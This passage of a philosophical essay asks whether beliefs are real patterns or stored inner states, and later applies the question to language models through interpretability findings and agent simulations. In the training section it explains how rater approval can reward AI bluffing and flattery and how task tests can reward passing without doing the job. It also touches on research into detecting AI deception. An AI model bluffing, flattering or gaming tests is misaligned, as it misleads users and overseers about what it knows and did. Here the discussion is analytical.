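In *Pattern and Being* (1993), Haugeland made a different complaint about Dennett's examples, arguing that many patterns are not made of parts you can identify beforehand. A dot is black whether or not it belongs to a bar, but pushing a piece of carved wood across a board is a chess move only if somebody is playing chess. The players also have to insist on certain standards. When a rook moves diagonally, they call it a mistake and put the piece back. The corresponding standard for beliefs would be rationality, and we hold people to it when we ask them to explain themselves. On this view, beliefs are real in the way that rooks are real, but their reality depends more on our practices than the example of the dots suggests. The argument is less persuasive about a mouse that avoids a cat, since nobody holds the mouse to a standard of rationality.

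Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a test with less room for the observer in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Their definition, which McAllister quotes, is technical, but it makes roughly three demands:

1. The pattern lets you predict things you haven't yet observed.
2. It lets you recover some information with less computation than a full list of the data would need.
3. No other real pattern would let a physically possible device make the same predictions more cheaply.

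The third demand gives Churchland what he needed, because beliefs would fail it if neuroscientists found a simpler way to make all the predictions we now make from people's beliefs. They have found nothing close so far, so beliefs pass for now. The lectern's desire to stay where it is fails at once, because "it doesn't move" is simpler. The test is less helpful in Ella's case. If Brown's and Jones's interpretations are equally simple, the test can't rule out either one in favor of the other, and they make different predictions anyway.

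McAllister objects that the third demand allows only one real pattern in any set of data, and that we have no reason to think the world is like that. The objection seems too harsh. A pattern is ruled out only by a more efficient one that does the same job, so the Earth's rotation and the tides can both leave real patterns in the height of the sea. He also complains that Ladyman and Ross rely on current physics to decide which devices are possible, when physics is one of the things the test should help us justify.

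Ladyman now puts more weight on finding the same thing in several independent ways. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after finding matching evidence in the magnetism of the ocean floor. A glider in the Game of Life can't be confirmed this way, because the only evidence for it is which cells are on. Beliefs meet this test fairly well. If a woman thinks there is milk in the fridge, you may find out from what she says, from her shopping list, or from how long she stares at the empty shelf. But these are all things she does, and evidence from inside her head would be independent in a stronger sense, as the magnetic evidence was for the geologists.

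Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter test, based on the system itself. He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern, and measures the difficulty by the length of the program needed to do it. For the chip thermostat, a very short program can read one number as the temperature and another as the set point. You could also pair each state of a boulder with a position in a chess game, but your program would have to list every pair, so the chess would come from your list rather than the boulder.

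People are quick to find patterns of the second kind. The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse worked at the time, illustrated this with a study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon. The scans appeared to show activity because the researchers had made so many comparisons. If you test 10,000 spots in a brain and accept any result that chance would produce once in a thousand tries, you can expect about ten false alarms.

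Millhouse's test is stricter than Dennett's, because the right behaviour isn't enough to pass it. Beliefs would be firmly real if a short program could turn a description of someone's brain and surroundings into a list of what she believes. They need not be inner sentences, since a short program might identify beliefs that are spread across many neurons. Nobody has written such a program or knows how long it would be. The test also allows for degrees, so some beliefs may be more real than others.

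### Is every pattern real?

McAllister, by contrast, argues that no test can separate real patterns from unreal ones. You can write any set of data as any pattern you like plus a remainder. Suppose 3, 1 and 4 mm of rain fall on three days. You can describe this as 7, 7 and 7 plus remainders of −4, −6 and −3. He argues that since the world produced all the data, something in the world must have produced each part of it, including the sevens.

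That doesn't follow. A man with £10 has £1,000 minus £990, even if nobody ever gave him £1,000. The causes of the rain determined the totals, and nothing else had to determine the numbers we chose to split them into.

He has a better argument against using compression as the test. If one cause stays the same while everything around it changes, its pattern might give the shortest description of the old data but not of the new, even though the cause is still operating. For example, a guest at a very polite dinner may think the soup is disgusting and give no sign of it. Mentioning the guest's opinion would not shorten an observer's record of that evening. This shows that a pattern can be too faint to pass Dennett's test on the data we have, but not that every pattern has a cause of its own.

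He is also right that what one scientist treats as noise can be evidence for another. Astronomers who photographed the spectra of stars used to ignore the lines that ozone in our atmosphere left on them. In 2005, Elizabeth Griffin went back to the old photographs to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. But the pattern she found helped to explain new facts, and the sevens don't help to explain any.

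If McAllister were right, beliefs would be real, but so would the patterns that astrologers see. The reality of beliefs would then do little to show that they deserve a place in science.

Most of the 2026 collection applies Dennett's idea outside psychology, to subjects such as physics, species and economic welfare. In the University of Arizona interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse, one of the editors, explains that the book grew out of a 2022 conference. Dennett had planned to answer each chapter but died before he could. Millhouse presents real patterns as an alternative to the view that scientific models, being imperfect, are only useful fictions.

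This wider use gives realists about belief a new argument. In his chapter, Wallace points out that if we treat everything above the most basic level of physics as a convenient fiction, then fluids, atoms and the scientists who study them are fictions as well as beliefs, because even our best theory of particles is probably an approximation to something deeper. If we still want to say that water is real, we can't reject beliefs just because they are made of something more basic.

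The argument removes one reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the case for beliefs is as strong as the case for water. Wallace notes that physicists have worked out much of how the laws of fluids follow from the behaviour of atoms. He thinks we have at most suggestive fragments of a similar account of how thought follows from the workings of the brain.

Wallace also asks what we add when we call a useful pattern real. A scientist who calls the pattern real does nothing differently from one who uses it without calling it real. For physics, he answers that the mathematics comes first, and that talk of objects is our best attempt to put it into words. Physicists can treat either the density of a fluid or the mass of each part of it as basic, and the equations work either way. If something similar is true of psychology, part of the argument over whether beliefs are real is about wording.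 Wallace suggests this only tentatively, because psychology has no such equations.

### Dispositions or stored records?

OECS notes that believing something typically disposes you to act as if it were true. Philosophers disagree about whether those dispositions are the belief or only a result of it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the first view. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he argued that to believe something is to fit a certain stereotype closely enough. For the belief about the milk, the stereotype includes the woman's surprise at an empty carton as well as her trips to the fridge. Because Schwitzgebel includes what people feel and think, he relies less than Dennett on what an outsider could observe. He also doesn't require people to be rational overall.

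Schwitzgebel's account deals easily with people who only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. He describes a philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when other students do, and she takes longer to notice that a black student is gifted. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He thinks a description of how she tends to speak, feel and act leaves nothing out.

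Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum replied in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that this doesn't explain why tendencies to say, feel and infer particular things go together. They hold that a belief is a structured representation that the mind stores and uses, and that psychologists can discover how people acquire, keep and change such representations. Juliet might have one belief that she reached by studying and another, stored separately, that she picked up much earlier, and different situations would bring out different beliefs. Researchers could test this, for example, by trying to change one of the two and seeing whether the other survives, whereas saying that she is "in between" doesn't suggest any particular experiment.

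In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, people read statements and learned whether each was true or false. People who were interrupted often remembered false statements as true, but were not especially likely to remember true ones as false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that we store what we read as true and need extra effort to reject it. Later experiments found exceptions, including statements that tell you something useful if they are false. Even so, it is hard to describe these results without mentioning something that people stored.

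Schwitzgebel can accept that representations cause many of our dispositions, while denying that having the right representation is what makes someone a believer. If we met Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, and found that he stored nothing like a sentence, Schwitzgebel could still say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe what beliefs are in creatures like us. Their account explains Juliet's behaviour better than Schwitzgebel's does, but his better explains why we would still call Rudolfo a believer.

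### Patterns that inner states help to sustain

You can combine the two views by saying that a belief is a pattern in what someone is disposed to do, think and feel, and that inner states help maintain the pattern. Body temperature is similar. Yours stays close to 37 degrees because you sweat, shiver and take off your coat. To explain why it is steady, a doctor has to look inside your body, even though no organ is your temperature.

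The woman's belief about the milk may depend on her memory of seeing the carton, on just having told her son about it and on a note on the door. If she forgets the carton, the note may sustain the pattern. If she loses the note as well, she will go to the shop, put milk on her list and stop offering people white coffee, all at once. We should then expect beliefs to remain coherent in new situations, because the same states are active in each. This view doesn't require a separate state for each belief, since one state could help sustain several.

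The combined view also makes the causal objection easier to answer. A person's inner states exist before she acts and help produce the action, while her belief is the condition those states keep her in. The view also doesn't require a choice between patterns and brain states. Ladyman mentions work by Daniel Burnston, who argues that neuroscientists' models of decision-making are based on real patterns in brain activity.

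The combined view's weakness is that "help to sustain" is too broad. The list inside Ned Block's machine helps to sustain a pattern of remarks about Rome. To exclude the machine, you have to add that the inner states must sustain the pattern by using information about what the belief is about, which raises Ramsey's question again of when a system uses a representation. If the states matched our beliefs one to one, the combined view would be hard to distinguish from Fodor's.

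### Useful fictions and unreal kinds

Two recent books argue that beliefs aren't real, but don't suggest that we should stop talking about them. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), the philosopher Adam Toon argues that we talk about beliefs as if people had notes or sentences inside them, using the familiar practice of writing things down and looking them up as a metaphor for the mind. Like other metaphors, it can convey something true. If you say that Anna has made a mental note of the time, you help me predict when she will arrive, whether or not there is anything like a note in her head.

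Toon can therefore accept that there are patterns in what people do, but he thinks "belief" means the imaginary note, whereas Dennett thinks it means the pattern. Toon's view also depends more on the brain than it may seem to. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, people really store something like notes, and the metaphor would be roughly true.

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) that beliefs exist but are not real. He uses "real" for natural kinds, the groupings that science discovers, such as gold or electrons. Weeds exist but are not real in this sense. A botanist has no use for the category, because all that weeds have in common is that gardeners don't want them. If beliefs are like weeds, "Anna believes the match is off" can be true even though no science will ever have a theory of belief as such.

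Zawidzki, who developed the idea of mindshaping, replies that Posłajko's arguments fail to rule out several kinds of realism, including Dennett's. Realists can also appeal to the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, which covers groups whose members share a cluster of features because some mechanism keeps those features together. Biological species are the usual example. If Dennett's realism is combined with Boyd's account, beliefs might qualify as a natural kind, provided that similar mechanisms sustain them in different people. Posłajko would have a stronger case if each person's brain sustained beliefs in a different way.

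In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry agrees with Posłajko that we are describing people, not pretending, when we say what they believe, but he defends the reality of beliefs. His examples of the many different things we call beliefs include two friends who think Poland will qualify for the World Cup, and a yard sign beginning "In this house, we believe", which one man used to recite like a mantra whenever he came home. A psychologist might well need different theories to explain a guess about football and a public declaration of loyalty.

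Even if Posłajko is right about kinds, beliefs may still have effects, just as bindweed can strangle bean plants whether or not botanists treat weeds as a kind.

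## What do language models show about the two explanations?

Philosophers who ask whether beliefs are patterns or inner states usually argue about people, whose brain activity nobody can record in full. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a large language model, the kind of artificial neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can also change any of its internal states and see how this affects its replies.

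The intentional stance seems to work on language models. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it said no. You could predict the second answer by supposing that ChatGPT believed its first. The physical stance would be hopeless, because the network has billions of weights. From the design stance, you could predict only that the answer would suit the question. Frankish compares this to predicting the replies of a chatbot that has learned a language you don't know. You could be confident that the replies would be appropriate, but you couldn't predict what they would be.

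Language models also test the design explanation in an unusual way, because their makers don't train them simply to have true beliefs.

### What training rewards

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how engineers train a language model. They give the network the start of an existing text, and it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. They then adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After doing this with vast amounts of text, they train the model further to produce replies that people, or other AI systems, rate highly. They may also reward it for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a test.

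Predicting text well is different from telling the truth. Suppose many texts ask the same question about history, and 70% of them give the right answer while 30% repeat a popular myth. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. If it gives the right answer a probability of *q*, its average penalty is:

−0.7 log<sub>2</sub> *q* − 0.3 log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *q*)

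The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.88 bits, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 2 bits, so training would make it give the myth more probability. The model could get below 0.88 bits only by using the rest of the text. It should predict the right answer if the opening paragraph suggests a careful historian, and the myth if it suggests a crank.

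Raters favour the truth only as far as they can recognise it. Suppose they approve every true answer, catch half of the false ones, and approve "I don't know" half the time. A confident guess with a 10% chance of being true would win approval 55% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), so training would favour bluffing. If the raters caught 90% of false answers, the same guess would win approval only 19% of the time, and training would favour admitting ignorance.

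The design explanation therefore predicts different behaviour from each kind of training:

| Training | What it rewards | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Continuing a text as its writer did | Truths where writers usually state them, common mistakes where writers make them, and lies from characters who lie |
| Pleasing raters | Replies that raters approve | Helpful answers, mostly true where raters can check, but sometimes flattering or overconfident where they can't |
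| Passing tasks | Results that pass a test | Close attention to whatever affects the result, including any way to pass without doing the job |

If you ask a well-trained model for a scene in which a murderer lies to the police, it will write the lies, and it is working as designed when it does. So even if you use Dennett's rule to work out what the model ought to believe, you can't assume that it will state those beliefs.

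Training still favors networks that contain information about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a network predict the next word in a physics textbook. They also think training can give inner states a function, as natural selection does. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training changes each weight in the direction that reduces error. I agree, because the design explanation already had to cover learning as well as evolution.

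Training reduces a model's errors, but it doesn't follow that the model wants to reduce them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare that inference to saying that every animal's goal is to pass on its genes. Evolution favoured animals that did so, but we don't expect a mouse to think about it.

### Is it only a library?

The stance might also work on language models just because they imitate the people who wrote their training text. The stance works on people, so it should work on a good imitation of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having beliefs of their own.

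Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend much of this view but find a problem with it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to the revolutionary leader Robespierre. Nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied that reference from its training text the way a photocopier copies the names on a page.

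Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a program had produced the same request by chance. They use this case to answer the objection that the name refers to him only because the person who typed the request intended it to refer to whoever the model described. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. No user intends anything in the chance case, but the theory still covers it if the model has intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald count that as some evidence that the model has them.

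This is fairly weak evidence. Someone who doubts that models have intentions can deny that the name refers to anyone when no person was involved, and Lederman and Mahowald admit some sympathy for that reply. Their argument from prediction is better. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers and how easily we can derive predictions from it. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is likely to be true of Lu, it may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An account of the training data and the weights would also explain this answer, but nobody could use it to predict the answer.

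The 1960s chatbot ELIZA doesn't count as a believer by the same standard. We can predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better from a list of its stock replies than from any beliefs we might attribute to it. The standard also limits how inconsistent a believer can be. A model might invent the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard and still have beliefs, especially if it then places Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything contradicted one another, we could predict nothing by attributing beliefs to it.

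### How much should we attribute?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the most generous position. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and argue that anything that can do this must also have beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. They think that calling it "just" autocomplete doesn't refute this, because a hundred-dollar bill is valuable even though it is made of dyed fibres. They also don't think its mistakes show that it has no mind. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

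Both replies are fair, but they only remove objections. Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list, would also seem to answer questions. Most people would want to know how it works before deciding whether it really does. Cappelen and Dever deny that studying a language model's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states, so they can't easily use the difference in machinery to distinguish ChatGPT from Block's machine.

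Frankish also judges language models by their behaviour, because he wants to use the approach most favourable to them. Yet he concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. He follows Dennett's advice not to attribute richer beliefs and desires than we need for prediction.

That advice suggests a limited reading of the Balzac conversation. To predict ChatGPT's replies, you have to suppose that it has information about Balzac and aims to reply suitably, but not that it cares about Balzac or wants Frankish to know the truth. The woman with milk in her fridge shows her belief about the milk in many kinds of action, whereas a chatbot that only converses can show a belief about Balzac only in what it writes.

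The limited reading is harder to defend for a model that can also act. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software. An agent may break a job into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. You can predict much of this from the user's goal and what the agent ought to believe about the code.

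Goldstein and Levinstein would attribute beliefs and desires to a language model only if it had internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, but they are less sure about the dispositions, partly because slightly rewording a request can change what a model does. An agent also gets its goals from the user, and may start each session with no memory of the last. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, but expect the question to be easier to settle for those who think beliefs are inner states, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

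### Looking for beliefs inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that such research should aim to solve, for AI systems, a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in the 1970s. Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out from them what he believed, wanted and meant. Davidson posed a similar problem, but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. For Chalmers, the ideal result would be a running log of everything relevant that a system believes, wants or supposes.

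Knowing which concepts are active inside an AI system would not be enough to distinguish its beliefs from its goals. Suppose researchers find that a system for assessing loans is representing a particular ethnic group and the refusal of loans. The same concepts would be active whether the system correctly represented that banks often refuse loans to members of that group or had refusing them as a goal.

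Chalmers allows for attitudes that are less demanding than ordinary belief and desire. A thermostat may represent that it is 60 degrees and aim for 70 without having a mind. Elsewhere he says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything. This lets people who disagree about machine minds make the same predictions. But if Dennett is right that being predictable in this way is all there is to believing, a quasi-belief that lets us predict enough behaviour is a belief.

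Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for an inner state to count as a belief:

- Accuracy: such states are mostly true.
- Coherence: they fit together, so that the system doesn't represent both a claim and its opposite as true.
- Uniformity: they work in the same way across different subjects.
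- Use: the system uses them to produce its output.

Early research relied on probes, which are small separate programs that learn to work out some fact from a network's internal activity alone. In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This showed that the network contained the information, but not that it used it. To test whether it did, the researchers changed the internal activity that represented a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

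Probes for truth have worked less well. A probe trained on sentences without "not" failed on sentences that contained it. A later study found one pattern of activity that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negative. A probe may also be tracking something that usually accompanies truth, such as what most people believe.

### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, two teams at Anthropic, led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, published companion papers that traced the steps between a request and a reply in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement for parts of the network that gave similar outputs with far fewer components active at once. Many of these components, which they called features, responded to something a person could recognise, such as a place or a rhyme. They then traced which features had activated which others.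 Because the replacement only approximated the original model, they also tested their conclusions by changing activity inside the original.

In one experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this kind of process as combining separately stored facts. In many cases, the model also used the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery produced the words in the right language.

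In another experiment, the model had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The words in the middle changed too, so the features affected more than the final word.

Ramsey and his colleagues thought that in networks like the small one that learned about dogs, it made no sense to ask which of two stored facts had led to a conclusion, the way we ask which fact made Inspector Clouseau suspect the butler. In the Dallas case the question does make sense, since researchers can change one step and see whether the answer changes. But the researchers found that step in the model's activity, not in its weights. As Chalmers points out, a network's activity corresponds to what someone is thinking at the moment, and its weights to what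 they believe even when asleep. The information that Dallas is in Texas could still be mixed up with thousands of other facts in the weights.

The table uses the distinction between information an observer can recover and a representation the system uses.

| Finding | Information? | Used representation? | A belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects true sentences | Yes | The probe alone can't establish this | Not shown |
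| The Othello board | Yes | Yes, changing it changes the predicted moves | Only in a thin sense, since the network does nothing but predict moves |
| Texas, on the way to Austin | Yes | Yes, replacing it changes the answer | Like a passing thought, not a lasting belief |
| "Rabbit", before the line begins | Yes, about the word to come | Yes, suppressing it changes the line | More like an intention |

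Friedman and Duede think that even a state that meets all four conditions might not be a belief. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason from this, without believing it. We find out whether she believes it by watching what she does after the trial, or when more is at stake. A probe that examines one kind of activity in one kind of task can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Researchers would have to follow the same state across many situations, so they need to study behaviour as well as machinery.

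They may also find a pattern in behaviour with no one inner state behind it, as with the chess program that got its queen out early. Smith and colleagues use a similar chess example, though they doubt that language models work in exactly this way. Still, the things we would call lies, for instance, may not all have the same cause inside a model.

### A belief box in a text file

Some systems have inner sentences that people can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss characters that Joon Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a file in English of its observations, goals and plans. A program selected the entries that seemed important and relevant and gave them to a language model, which wrote the character's plan for the day. One character, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went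 round the town inviting the other residents and asking them what they would like to do at the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a character's belief is a sentence in its file, which is very close to Fodor's belief box. You could test this by deleting every mention of the party from the file. If they are right, the character should stop inviting people.

But the file explains only part of the behaviour. In Fodor's account of why Anna stayed at home, a simple mechanism combined two sentences because of their form. In Smallville, a language model with billions of weights combines the sentences, and it need not contain any sentences itself. So the characters fit Dennett's suggestion that symbols are a later addition to older machinery at least as well as they fit Fodor's theory.

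### The model, the character or the conversation?

To predict what an agent will do, you need to know what it believes and what it wants. Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder with language models than with animals. We can safely assume that an animal wants to eat, escape danger, fight off rivals and mate, so we can often work out what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows which basic desires, if any, to attribute to a language model. In an ordinary conversation, it also acts only by writing. We may catch a person who denies having a key by watching him unlock the door, but with a chatbot we often have only two conflicting pieces of text.

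What a model seems to believe also depends heavily on the conversation. Suppose you tell a model that it is 1480 and your ship is nearing the edge of the world, and it replies as a terrified sailor. It may be playing a part and still have the belief we would attribute to it in other conversations, that the Earth is round. Your description may have temporarily changed what it believes. Or it may be following an instruction to write false things. Smith and colleagues think these possibilities are often hard to tell apart, and there may not always be a fact that settles which is right.

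One way to investigate is to interrupt the story and ask the model how far it is from Lisbon to Tokyo. If it gives the right distance and then returns to the sailor's terror, we can explain both replies by saying that it has accurate information about the Earth and is playing a sailor who doesn't. Similarly, we predict the next line of an actor playing Hamlet from Hamlet's belief that his uncle is a murderer, but we predict the actor's response to a fire alarm from his own belief that he is in a theatre. Both patterns exist, but the actor's own beliefs predict his behaviour in far more situations. If the model kept saying that the Earth was flat whatever you did, you would have less reason to attribute a different belief to anything other than the character.

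Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways to deal with this instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or a single agent might have the same goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write things it doesn't believe. Frankish assumes the agent is a copy of the model running on a physical computer, because an abstract model can't cause anything. But he allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent.

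The answer may differ for beliefs and desires. Much of a model's general information, such as where Dallas is, comes from weights that stay the same between conversations. Its more specific goals come mostly from what the user or developer has written. This suggests that the stable pattern of belief belongs largely to the model, while many of the desires belong to the conversation, or to a character within it. This division would fail if a model's answers to simple factual questions varied as much between conversations as its goals do. If the division is right, changing the weights so that the model places Dallas in California should affect its answers in nearly every conversation, while asking it to stop playing chess and write a poem should affect only the conversation in which you ask.
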